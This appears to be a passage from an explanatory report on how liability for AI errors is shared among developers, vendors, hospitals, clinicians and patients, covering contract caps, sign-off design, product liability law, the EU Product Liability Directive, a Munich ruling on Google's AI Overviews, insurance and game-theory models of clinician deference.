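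Most AI vendors appear to cap their own liability. An unsigned compilation at stateofai.pages.dev puts the share at 88% and attributes the figure to the contract-rating firm TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre. The compilation is a weak source, since the cap it gives for Anthropic's commercial terms differs from the one in the terms themselves.

An indemnity can shift a loss to either party. Under the May 2025 agreement, a business customer indemnifies OpenAI against other people's claims related to any application the customer builds. The agreement caps the customer's claim against OpenAI at a year's fees, but the cap does not apply to this indemnity.

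A hospital may have to read several documents to find out which terms apply. DeepHealth (2026), for example, has a general licence for its imaging software and a separate addendum that overrides it for cloud services, including the cloud version of its brain product.

### Who pays the remainder

Suppose that the hospital paid the vendor $120,000 in the past year, the vendor paid the model developer $30,000, and both contracts cap claims at 12 months' fees. The result depends on which clauses apply:

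| | Model developer | Vendor | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims succeed, up to the caps | $30,000 | $90,000 | $1,880,000 |
| A wrong output breaks no promise | $0 | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| The court orders the developer to pay $500,000 of the $2 million, and the vendor has indemnified it | $0 | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |

In the first row, the hospital recovers $120,000 from the vendor, which recovers $30,000 of that from the developer. This is the hospital's best result under the caps, but the hospital still bears 94% of the loss. It may well recover nothing, because the model developers' terms also exclude "indirect" and "consequential" losses, and the parties could dispute whether a payment to a patient is such a loss.

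In the third row, the patient has also sued the developer. She never agreed to the cap, so it does not bind her. But the developer can pass its costs on to the vendor, and a small vendor may go bankrupt. All three results apply only if a court would enforce the clauses, which depends on liability law.

A cap also affects how much a developer will spend to prevent errors. Suppose the developer could stop its model from omitting findings by spending $200,000. For all parties combined, this would be worthwhile if it prevented even one such injury. But if the error costs the developer only the $30,000 it owes under its contract with the vendor, it saves money by leaving the fault in place. It may still fix the fault to protect its reputation or avoid claims from many vendors at once.

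Hopkins and colleagues distinguish compensating for a harm from stopping, correcting or preventing it. The hospital's $120,000 is compensation, and the model may go on omitting bleeds unless the contract also gives the hospital the right to a correction.

### Sign-offs, banners and labels

A product's design can move risk onto the user, just as a contract clause can. Suppose the drafting software won't release a report until the radiologist clicks "I have reviewed the images and agree with this report". She has 80 minutes for 40 scans, and a proper reading takes six minutes, so she can read only 13 properly. To finish the queue, she has to sign the other 27 after a quick look or none, but the hospital's records will show 40 completed reviews.

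A company can easily add a warning banner such as "AI can make mistakes." The banner gives the company evidence that the user knew about the risk, even if she has seen it thousands of times and it has never identified a specific error. The label "decision support" implies that the user makes the decision and the software only contributes. This is accurate if she has the time and information to reach a different conclusion. Otherwise, she is the decision-maker more in law than in practice.

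Contracts and design can reinforce each other. Google makes customers "solely responsible" for the actions of its agentic services, which carry out tasks themselves. It also forbids customers to bypass requests for human confirmation automatically. These requests can let a user stop a harmful action if she understands what she is approving, but if she has to approve hundreds of actions an hour, they mainly create a record that she approved them.

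Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates to 12 November 2026, requires stricter sign-off. Before anyone acts on an AI recommendation about a person's diagnosis, loan or job, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" it and have the authority to change it. The reviewer "remains responsible" for the result, and the affected person must be told that AI was involved. Anthropic's earlier *Usage policy update* applied its high-risk requirements only to outputs that reach consumers. The German bank's loan consultants could not have met the current standard, because they had no power to change a refusal.

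The review requirement is also meant to protect the people affected by a decision, since the policy waives it for some decisions that wholly favour them, such as paying an insurance claim, where a reviewer would have little harm to prevent. But the policy does not specify how long a meaningful review takes. Failing to review violates the policy, and under the commercial terms, customers indemnify Anthropic, without a cap, against other people's claims related to uses that violate it. If the radiologist signs a diagnosis without reading it, the vendor may have to cover any claim the patient brings against Anthropic. A prudent vendor would ask the hospital for a matching indemnity, which would move the risk to whoever employs the person who signs.

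### Agency laundering and accountability sinks

The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham introduced the term "agency laundering" for avoiding responsibility by giving a technology a role in a decision and then letting that role prevent others from demanding an account of the result. Their examples include the algorithmic evaluation of schoolteachers. The bank's managers would be laundering their agency if they told a refused customer that the computer had decided, since they had chosen the computer, set its task and taken away the consultants' veto.

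A manager can use an opaque system without laundering responsibility by accounting for the choice, for example by saying, "We chose this tool, here is how we tested it, and we will review your case."

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the business writer Dan Davies describes "accountability sinks", arrangements that break the link between the people who make decisions and the people affected by them. A rule book can be a sink as easily as a computer can. These arrangements do harm mainly by blocking feedback. The German bank's customer who disputed the reason for his refusal may have found a fault in the tool, but nobody who could have fixed it learned of his complaint.

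When a radiologist signs a language model's draft report without reading it, the patient's family can easily find someone to blame, because her name is on the report. But she can't fix the model or lengthen her working day. If the hospital treats an error in the report as her personal failure, it may discipline her and leave the cause in place.

### Telling deliberate shifting from neglect

A hospital that gives its radiologist two minutes to review each scan may be shifting the blame to her on purpose, or its managers may never have worked out how long a review takes. The schedule and her signature look the same in both cases. One way to tell is to find out when the managers learned that she could not properly review each scan in that time, and what they did next.

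Suppose she opens the images for only a third of the reports she signs, and the software logs this. If nobody has looked at the logs, the hospital has been negligent. If the managers have seen them, keep both the schedule and the compulsory signature, and cite her signature when a patient sues, they are deliberately shifting the risk onto her. Managers who respond by giving her more time, or by replacing the signature with a record of which scans she actually read, are not deliberately shifting the risk.

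The same test applies to vendors. If a full check takes as long as an unaided reading, a vendor contradicts itself when it promises that its drafts will halve reading time but requires customers to check every draft in full. Its salespeople and lawyers may not have discussed this with each other. But once a hospital has pointed out the conflict, a vendor that changes neither the promise nor the requirement is profiting from checks that it knows customers will not do.

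Neglect can harm patients as badly as deliberately shifting risk, and may deserve as much blame, but the remedies differ. A negligent manager may fix the problem after seeing the logs, whereas one who benefits from the arrangement will probably change it only if it starts to cost the hospital money.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, examined how people avoid answering for AI systems. They analysed 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, of whom 13 had technical roles, seven legal ones and seven worked on AI's social side. They grouped the results into nine categories:

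- responsibility spread across many organisations;
- actors that nobody can punish;
- gaps in regulation;
- systems that people cannot understand or trace;
- the system's lack of moral capacity;
- oversight that cannot keep pace;
- the displacement of accountability onto others;
- rhetoric that presents AI as beyond control;
- commercial pressure.

Displacement takes four forms in their scheme, which the cases in earlier sections help to illustrate:

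| Form | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blame deflection | A party uses disclaimers, terms or design to send blame elsewhere | A vendor's terms make the hospital responsible for every output |
| Automation bias | People stop judging for themselves | Radiologists adopt wrong suggestions about mammograms |
| Anthropomorphism | People treat the system as the one to blame | A bank customer is angry with "the computer" |
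| Nominal responsibility | A person answers for a decision on paper but lacks the authority to intervene | A reviewer has to sign drafts that she may not change |

Nguyen and colleagues identify ways companies displace accountability, but their study can't show how often companies use them. They found 33 passages on blame deflection and only six on nominal responsibility, and they caution that such counts do not measure how common a problem is. They recruited the professionals through LinkedIn and personal contacts, and one researcher coded all the interviews.

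Nguyen and colleagues mainly argue that some arrangements make accountability unachievable, however hard people try. This is convincing for attempts to punish software, but less so for disclaimers, because the parties could write different ones. They partly allow for this, since they hold that accountability can become possible again if the arrangement changes.

### Developers who accept the risk

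Some developers have taken on liability that they could have tried to pass to users. Digital Diagnostics, formerly IDx, makes a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. In 2018 the FDA authorised it to give a result without a specialist interpreting the image. The company carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the system's diagnoses when clinics use it as intended. Its founder, Michael Abràmoff, and two co-authors argued in 2020 that it would be wrong to hold clinicians fully liable when they use the system because they are not comfortable making the diagnosis themselves.

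*The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told a health summit held by Tanner's publication that this might be a sign of more technology companies accepting shared liability. He also described a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI developers over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them, and said that responsibility lies with the health system for now. The American Medical Association wants responsibility to fall on whoever is able to prevent harm.

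A developer may accept liability because buyers would otherwise refuse the product. It can also spread the cost better than a clinic can. Suppose that one in 50,000 eye screenings leads to a successful claim of $500,000. A clinic that screens 500 patients a year would face a claim about once a century, but that claim could ruin it. A developer whose customers screen 100,000 patients a year can expect about two claims a year and cover them by adding $10 to the price of each screening.

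The offer also gives buyers some evidence of quality, because a promise to pay for errors costs less for the company with the better product. A competitor whose system caused five times as many claims would have to add $50 per screening, whereas stating that the system is accurate costs both companies the same.

In both examples, the system does much of the work without a clinician's judgement, so the developer has fewer people to pass the loss to. If developers pay when their systems act alone but not when a person signs off, they have a financial reason to keep requiring a signature even after the person's review has stopped catching errors.

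Model developers also accept one risk from business customers, that an output infringes someone's copyright or other intellectual property. Anthropic announced an indemnity against this risk in December 2023, according to Mollod's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. OpenAI offers one too, and Google Cloud lists the services its indemnity covers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI makes a similar promise about wrong answers.

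The difference makes commercial sense. A customer can't compare an output with everything in the training data, whereas the developer chose that data and would probably have to defend its use in court anyway. The harm from a wrong answer, which can include brain damage, depends more on what the customer does with the answer.

OpenAI's copyright promise does not apply if the customer should have known that the output was infringing, or if anyone modified it. A publisher that edits AI-written text may therefore lose this protection. So may a hospital whose radiologist corrects a draft, as the duty to verify requires, although copyright claims over radiology reports are unlikely.

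### What insurance covers

The hospital's insurer may have to pay the remaining $1.88 million. Many policies do not mention AI, so cover depends on their general wording. A malpractice policy normally covers a negligent reading of a scan regardless of which tools the doctor used.

Some insurers have started to exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording in the US, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest applies to bodily injury and property damage. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professionals. It applies to almost any claim arising from the use of AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities, though AIG said it had no plans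 at the time to use its exclusions.

Insurers worry about many customers suffering the same loss at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance of a large claim each year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year and set its prices accordingly. If all the hospitals use the same AI model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a fault in it harms a patient at every hospital, the average is still ten claims a year. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and faces 1,000 claims in a bad one.

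Other firms sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London introduced a policy that pays for claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected, for example if its accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. This protects a hospital against a model that deteriorates, but it may not cover the missed bleed if the model was making no more errors than expected. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with audits, which gives developers a reason to fix faults so that they can get cover.

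An uninsured user can lose far more than she earned from the work. Suppose the radiologist is an independent contractor whose malpractice policy excludes AI, and the court orders her, not the hospital, to pay the $2 million. She can't claim under the vendor's contract, because the hospital signed it. She could argue that the hospital left her no time to read the scan, but she would have to pay her own lawyers. If her assets total $600,000, the patient will go without at least $1.4 million unless one of them can recover it from the hospital or the companies.

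## How liability law divides the loss

The contracts in the previous section determine which company reimburses which, but the patient signed none of them. To get any money she has to win a claim, or settle one she could plausibly have won. She can sue the radiologist, the hospital and the companies that made the software, and she has to prove something different against each.

| Defendant | Basis of the claim | What the patient has to prove | How opacity gets in the way |
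|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Negligence | She fell short of a competent colleague's care, and this caused the injury | Few agreed standards for when following a system is reasonable |
| Hospital, as employer | Vicarious liability | Its radiologist was negligent at work | The same |
| Hospital, for its own failings | Negligence | Its schedule, training or choice of system was careless and caused the injury | The evidence is in internal records |
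| Developer | Product liability | The software had a defect that caused the injury | One error does not prove a defect, and the developer holds the test data |

### Negligence of the radiologist

A negligence claim requires that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a harm that led to a loss (Narayanan and Potkewitz, 2024, *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms*). A radiologist clearly owes a duty to the patient whose scan she reports. To decide whether she breached it, courts usually compare her with a conscientious average doctor in the same situation (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025, *Explainability matters*). Following medical guidelines helps her defence but does not guarantee that she will win.

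If the bleed is visible on the images, an expert witness can look at the scan, which the hospital still has, and say whether a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed. The patient does not need to know at this stage why the language model left it out of the draft.

The patient's claim is harder to prove if the doctor relied on something nobody could see in the images, such as the system's estimate of a 10% risk that a bleed would grow. The patient must then show that a competent doctor would not have trusted that figure, and there may be no guideline against trusting it. Wei and colleagues expect a doctor to have a good initial defence if her conclusion matched the system's, unless the system was obviously wrong. To overcome that defence, the patient would need evidence that the doctor should have been suspicious, which is hard to find in a number that came without an explanation.

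Causation is often the hardest element to prove, with or without AI. Suppose a timely operation would have given the patient a 40% chance of avoiding brain damage, and her loss is $2 million. Where the law requires her to show that the operation would more likely than not have prevented the damage, she gets nothing. France, Italy and many US states allow compensation for the lost chance itself, which would be worth about $800,000. German law presumes causation if the doctor made a gross error of a kind likely to cause such an injury.

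### Liability of the hospital

Most patients want the hospital to pay, because it has more money than the radiologist. An employer is liable for an employee's negligence if the negligence is closely connected with the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. But the patient must first prove that the employee was negligent. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024), written by a team of clinicians, lawyers and computer scientists, points out that the judgment therefore rests on a finding that the clinician was at fault, even when the hospital pays the whole sum.

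The patient can also sue the hospital for its own negligence, such as failing to train its staff or scheduling 40 scans in 80 minutes. This claim fits the facts better if the schedule was the real problem. However, she would need the worklists, the software's logs and the managers' emails, and she would have to show that a reasonable hospital would have allowed more time. A claim against the radiologist is easier to prove because an expert can review the one scan. That claim may also be enough, because a court could well find that the radiologist should have refused to sign reports without time to check them.

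Some European countries treat claims against hospitals as contract claims, which makes them easier for patients to bring. Wei and colleagues explain that contract law typically presumes fault, so the hospital has to prove that it was diligent. Patients may also have longer to sue. In Italy, they have ten years for a contract claim and five for a claim in tort, the branch of law that covers wrongs outside contracts.

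### Product liability of the developer

In a product liability claim, the patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the developer was careless. US law traditionally distinguishes defects in manufacturing, in design, and in warnings or instructions. European law has a single test, which is whether the product lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

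One missed bleed does not meet either test. Rapid OH, the software that flags fluid build-up in the brain, missed about one in ten affected scans in its published tests, so a hospital that uses it should expect misses. A patient would have to show more, for example that the error rate in practice was much worse than the published one, or that a better design would have removed a weakness with small bleeds. Her expert would need the test results, the training data and the version of the model that read her scan, all of which the developer has. By the time of a trial, the developer may have replaced the model several times.

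Wei and colleagues also suggest that, under the European test, a diagnostic algorithm that overlooks a lesion may perform badly without being unsafe in the way an exploding battery is. This distinction seems weak for a device meant to find dangerous conditions, but a developer could still use it to prolong a lawsuit. Product liability lawsuits were already rare in Europe. A 2018 evaluation that Wei and colleagues cite found 547 cases in 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016, or little more than one per country per year.

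In England and Wales, the patient's claim may fail before she gets to prove a defect. Lawton and colleagues explain that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 appears not to count software as a product unless it comes with hardware. The Act also judges a product as it was when the producer supplied it, so it doesn't cover a fault introduced by a later update. A producer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

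American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that the Character.AI chatbot app was a product to the extent that the alleged defects were in the app rather than in the ideas it expressed. That was a preliminary ruling by one trial court. Its distinction would be hard to apply to a radiology system that writes text, because the defect is a sentence missing from that text.

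### The learned-intermediary rule

A patient might instead argue that the developer should have warned her that the system misses bleeds. In most US states this claim would fail if the developer had adequately warned her doctor. Under the learned-intermediary rule, makers of prescription drugs and medical devices can satisfy their duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. The rule took its name from a 1966 appeals court decision about a drug that damaged a patient's eyesight.

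The rule makes sense for drugs. Suppose a blood thinner is dangerous for people with kidney disease. The manufacturer has no contact with the patient, but her doctor can test her kidneys and prescribe something else if the result is bad. The doctor can act on a warning about this risk without knowing how the drug works at the molecular level.

Some warnings about AI are equally useful. If the developer says that its system is unreliable on scans from a certain machine, the radiologist can disregard its output for those scans. But if the developer warns only that the system misses one bleed in ten, she does not know which scans to worry about. She would have to read every scan as if she had no system, and she can do that only if the hospital gives her the time. She cannot work out a prognosis herself, so a similar warning about prognoses gives her no way to protect the patient.

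A doctor usually chooses the drug, but a hospital's managers choose the software and its alert threshold, so a warning in the technical documents may reach the purchasing department but never the radiologist.

The learned-intermediary rule has an exception that could cover such cases. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, says that a manufacturer must warn the patient directly if it has reason to know that doctors will not be in a position to reduce the risk. A developer that knew its customers allowed two minutes per scan might fall under this exception. But a patient in the emergency department can do even less with the warning than the radiologist can. A claim that the design was defective suits her better, and the rule does not block it because it covers only warnings.

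### Clinicians as liability sinks

Lawton and colleagues argue that these rules together make the clinician a "liability sink", who absorbs liability for an AI system's recommendations despite having little influence over them. The term comes from the heat sink, a piece of metal that draws heat away from an electronic component. The idea resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but Elish was mainly describing how the public assigns blame, while Lawton and colleagues are describing whom it pays to sue.

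Most clinical AI systems produce a recommendation, which the clinician accepts or replaces with her own decision. Under National Health Service guidance in England, a healthcare professional must take the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. Developers also have a reason to keep this arrangement, because a system that supports a decision gets regulatory approval faster and more cheaply than one that makes a diagnosis.

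When something goes wrong, the patient's lawyer compares the possible claims. A claim against the developer requires expensive experts and may fail because software is not a product. A claim against the clinician needs less evidence, and her employer can afford to pay. The clinician or her employer could then ask the developer to contribute under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. To succeed, they would have to prove that the developer was itself liable to the patient, which is what the patient's lawyer wanted to avoid. The developer may also have excluded such claims by contract.

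Lawton and colleagues make a strong case about where claims will go first, but they don't show that clinicians will lose them. A court still has to find that the clinician was negligent, and a doctor who reasonably trusted a well-tested system may not have been. The patient could then be left without compensation, and would bear the loss instead of the clinician. Lawton and colleagues also offer no data on actual claims. Their lead author, who heads clinical AI at an English hospital trust, listed being "a potential liability sink" among his competing interests.

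The clinician usually doesn't pay personally either, but she bears the finding of fault and the distress that goes with it. Lawton and colleagues cite research on "second victims", clinicians who suffer depression or post-traumatic stress after an incident. Learning from a mistake can help these clinicians recover. Lawton and colleagues expect this to be harder if nobody can explain why the system made the error, because the clinician may then learn only not to use it.

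Lawton and colleagues suggest changing what the system produces. For a patient with diabetes, software could predict the likely blood test results and heart attack risk under each treatment, and the doctor and patient would choose together. The doctor would then have a real decision to make, and it would be fairer to hold her responsible for it. She still could not check the predictions, so they also want British product liability law to cover faulty AI information, as the EU was then planning to do.

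### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and treats software as a product, including AI systems and standalone software. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A patient harmed in 2027 by software that the hospital installed in 2024 will therefore usually depend on the old rules.

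If the patient sues the vendor of the drafting software, she still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but the Directive makes this easier in several ways.

1. **Disclosure.** She presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as the scan, the draft and an expert's statement that the bleed was visible. The court can then order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, including test results, with protection for trade secrets.
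2. **Presumption after refusal.** If the vendor does not comply, the court presumes that the software was defective.
3. **Presumption for complex cases.** If she has the documents but technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that she shows they are likely.
4. **Rebuttal.** The vendor can try to disprove what the court has presumed.

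The third step addresses opacity. Suppose the documents show that the system omits small bleeds from 8% of its drafts, while comparable products omit them from 1%. Nobody can say why it omitted this patient's bleed, but she may be able to show that a defect is likely. If the system's rate is also 1%, she probably can't, and the presumption will not help her. National courts will have to decide what counts as excessive difficulty.

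The court also presumes a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctions in normal use. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.

Two other rules matter when a doctor fails to check the output. First, a company's liability to the patient does not shrink because a third party also contributed to the harm. The vendor can't reduce her compensation because the radiologist signed without looking, though it may ask the hospital to contribute afterwards. Second, no contract can limit or exclude the company's liability to the injured person, so the caps in the vendor's terms don't affect her claim. They may still affect the hospital's claim against the vendor if the hospital pays her first and then tries to recover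 the money.

The Directive also covers faults that arise after the sale. Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian guide for small software businesses, that a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update for as long as it controls the software. Companies generally keep the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, although member states may remove it. Developers of opaque systems have an interest in that defence, but it would not protect a developer that skipped an available test, because it depends on what science could have revealed.

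#### Losses without cover

The Directive entitles people to compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to private property and data. It does not cover money lost in other ways. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand to act for customers will be liable without fault for injuries the agent causes, but not for money the agent loses. The Directive covers the patient with brain damage, but not a loan applicant whom the German bank's tool wrongly refused, or April, the job applicant, unless the rejection made her ill. A law firm's client who loses a case over a false citation would also need another basis for a claim.

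The European Commission's second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, was meant to help with claims outside product liability that depend on somebody's fault. According to Narayanan and Potkewitz, the draft would have let courts presume a causal link between a fault and the AI output that caused the harm, and would have required providers of high-risk systems to disclose documentation. The loan applicant could have used such rules against the bank. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in October, while a leading centre-right member said the EU's existing rules on AI were enough.

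#### Late national laws

Each member state must write the Directive into its national law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. In June, about a third of the states had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Austria's draft was open for comment until 12 November, and on 4 December Januschewsky found that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

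A delay matters because people generally can't rely on a directive in a lawsuit against a private company. An Austrian patient would have to use the old Austrian law, which the courts would interpret in line with the Directive as far as the law's wording allows. She might also be able to sue the state for missing the deadline, but that would take a second lawsuit.

### The Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries

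A German court has rejected the argument that a company escapes liability for false AI output because users can check it. The case concerned Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. When someone searched for a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam", the answer was yes, and the overview linked the publisher and its subsidiary to companies accused of tricking people into subscriptions. Neither had any connection to those companies. The overview's first source was a law firm's article that mentioned neither the publisher nor its subsidiary.

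The publishers complained to Google in February 2026 and then went to court. In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, the Munich Regional Court I ordered Google to stop making most of the contested claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

German courts have long treated search engines leniently, because they only help people find what others have written. An operator had to act only after someone pointed out an obvious violation. The Munich court held that this leniency does not apply to AI Overviews. Google's system wrote the summary in its own words and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, so the court attributed them to Google. The court added that the publishers could not sue anyone else, because no other website had made these claims.

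Google replied that users could follow the links and know not to trust AI output blindly. The court rejected this defence for several reasons. Under German press law, a newspaper is liable for a false headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects it. The overview likewise gave a complete answer with no sign that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it. The court also remarked that having to verify every link would "significantly diminish the very utility of the feature", as translated in PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. Similarly, the vendor that promises to halve reading time undermines that promise by requiring a full check of every draft.

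Following the links may not show whether an answer is correct. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis in which 91% of the overviews' answers were correct, but the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct ones.

The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggest. The court ordered Google to stop, which under German law does not require fault, and awarded no damages. The injured party was also a publisher rather than the user, and it could not make strangers check what they read about it. A radiologist, by contrast, has a professional duty to check, and the patient depends on that check. A visible warning might have weakened one of the court's reasons, but not its broader point that a false statement remains the speaker's responsibility even if others could disprove it.

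Google said that the ruling was not yet final and, according to Security Management, announced an appeal. Other German courts disagree with one another. On 1 June, in a trademark and unfair competition case, a Berlin court decided that AI summaries are not the search company's own commercial statements, because users understand that the summaries draw on other websites. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the German law firm Grünecker, finds this closer to the traditional treatment of intermediaries. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (2026), sees the courts converging on the Munich view and notes that an appeal court in Hamm has allowed a related case to go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

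### Laws against blaming the machine

A company might also say that its AI system acted on its own. Air Canada refused to honour a discount that its website's chatbot had promised a customer, and called the chatbot "a separate legal entity", but a Canadian tribunal sided with the customer (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). Schneier argues that the opposite ruling would reward companies for replacing staff with AI, since they are liable when an employee makes the same mistake.

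California has written a similar principle into statute. AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. If the patient's hospital were in California, it could not avoid liability by arguing that the system had produced the draft on its own. It could still argue that its staff had been careful, that the error did not cause the injury, or that someone else was at fault. The statute only removes a defence, so the patient would still have to prove negligence or a defect.

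### Placing the loss on the cheapest avoider

Courts and legislators can also assign losses in a way that reduces accidents. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the party that can avoid a loss most cheaply should bear it, because that party will then have a reason to avoid it. The Munich ruling fits this idea, although the court did not use it. Google could have checked the summary against its sources once, whereas every reader would have had to repeat the check.

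Suppose that 200 hospitals use a system with a fault that causes ten injuries a year, each costing $500,000.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Injuries prevented | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tests and retrains the model | $1 million | 8 | $4 million |
| Every hospital gives its radiologists more time | $10 million | 9 | $4.5 million |

The developer is the cheapest avoider here. If the law places the loss on the hospitals, each can expect to pay $25,000 a year but would have to spend $50,000 on extra time to avoid most of it. None of them will spend that, so all ten injuries continue. The hospitals could in theory jointly pay the developer to fix the fault, but each would prefer to let the others pay. If the law places the loss on the developer, it will spend $1 million on the fix to save $4 million.

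Responsibility for the loss depends on the kind of error. If the system fails only with one type of scanner and the manual includes a clear warning about this, the hospital that owns the scanner can avoid the loss by switching the system off. A radiologist who is already looking at the images can catch a large, obvious bleed with almost no extra effort. Opacity is generally a reason to hold the developer responsible, because it makes errors hard for users to catch. But if the developer had to pay for every error, including those caused by hospitals' carelessness, hospitals would have less reason to be careful.

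In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the loss it would be expected to prevent. The same calculation was used earlier to decide whether checking is worthwhile. At an error rate of 0.5%, a check cost more than it saved, so a radiologist who skipped it would not be negligent under this test. But courts in medical cases usually look at professional practice instead, and lawyers have to check citations whatever the cost.

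If courts did apply Hand's test, five patients in every thousand would suffer from an error that it was reasonable not to catch, so they could not win a negligence claim. They might not win a product liability claim either, since a system that is right 99.5% of the time may be as safe as anyone is entitled to expect. The patients would then bear the loss, which they have no means of avoiding.

### The Oracle and the AI Colleague

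Wei and colleagues use a simple game-theory model to study how liability affects doctors who want to avoid it. They compare two imaginary systems, an "Oracle" that gives a diagnosis without explanation and an "AI Colleague" that justifies its diagnosis as fully as another doctor would.

#### Agreeing with the Oracle

Let *L* be the cost to the doctor of being fully liable, and *a* the share of cases in which the system is right. If she overrules a correct Oracle, she bears *L*. If she follows a wrong one, she bears a smaller cost *X*, because she can say that the system misled her and the manufacturer may have to share the loss. She bears nothing when her decision is correct. Agreeing therefore costs her (1 − *a*) × *X* on average and disagreeing costs *a* × *L*, so agreeing is safer when

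*a* > *X* / (*X* + *L*).

If she would bear the full loss either way, the threshold for following the system is 50%. If following a wrong system halves her liability, the threshold falls to a third. In theory, she would then protect herself by following a system that is wrong more often than right, although regulators are unlikely to approve such a system. Wei and colleagues call following AI advice for legal protection a new form of defensive medicine.

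The size of *X* is uncertain. Wei and colleagues expect the manufacturer to bear a good part of the loss, while Lawton and colleagues expect the clinician to bear nearly all of it, at least in England. If the doctor's expected costs were proportional to the shares of mock jurors who sided with the patient in the brain-bleed experiment, the threshold would be about 41%.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that the doctor has no opinion of her own about the case and so treats every output as equally likely to be right. Suppose instead that she is right in 95% of cases and the system in 85%, with independent errors and yes-or-no answers. When they disagree, she is right 77% of the time. If following a wrong system halves her liability, her expected liability is 0.77 × 0.5*L*, or about 0.39*L*, when she agrees and 0.23*L* when she overrules it, so overruling is better for both her and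 the patient. If following it cuts her liability by 80%, her expected liability from agreeing is only 0.15*L*, and she has a reason to defer even though she is probably right. Deference thus becomes a problem only if the law is much more lenient towards doctors who agree with the system.

In the model, she is also fully liable whenever she wrongly overrules the system, but negligence law would excuse her if she had good reasons. Recording those reasons could reduce her risk of liability when she disagrees with the system.

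#### Checking the AI Colleague

With the AI Colleague, the doctor is fully liable for every wrong decision, because the explanation should have let her spot the error. She can either accept every output or assess each one herself. Wei and colleagues also rate her diligence *d* and the system's explainability *e* from 0 to 1. They assume that she catches an error with probability *d* × *a* × *e*, and wrongly rejects a correct output with probability (1 − *d*) × (1 − *a* × *e*).

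Suppose the system is 70% accurate and perfectly explainable, and her diligence is 0.8. In 1,000 cases the system makes 300 errors, and she would make the same 300 if she always agreed with it. If she assesses each case, she misses 132 of those errors and wrongly rejects 42 correct outputs, for a total of 174 errors. If explainability is only 0.5, the total rises to 307, slightly more than if she always agreed.

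Assessing pays if her diligence exceeds

(1 − *ae*) / [(1 − *a*)*e* + 1 − *ae*].

With perfect explainability this is always 0.5, so even a fairly careless doctor should think for herself. Wei and colleagues conclude that explainability turns the system into a tool and gives control back to the doctor. But the result is fragile when the system is accurate:

| Accuracy | Diligence needed if *e* = 1 | Diligence needed if *e* = 0.9 | Diligence needed if *e* = 0.5 |
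|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

If a system is right 99% of the time, even a small flaw in the explanations makes always agreeing with the system the better policy for most doctors. This would also be better for their patients, because in this half of the model the doctor's liability increases with the number of errors.

The two probability formulas are assumptions unsupported by data. They imply that people catch a larger share of errors as systems become more accurate, whereas Bainbridge's argument about attention suggests the reverse. The model also leaves out the time an assessment takes. Including that time would make agreement more attractive, especially when errors are rare.

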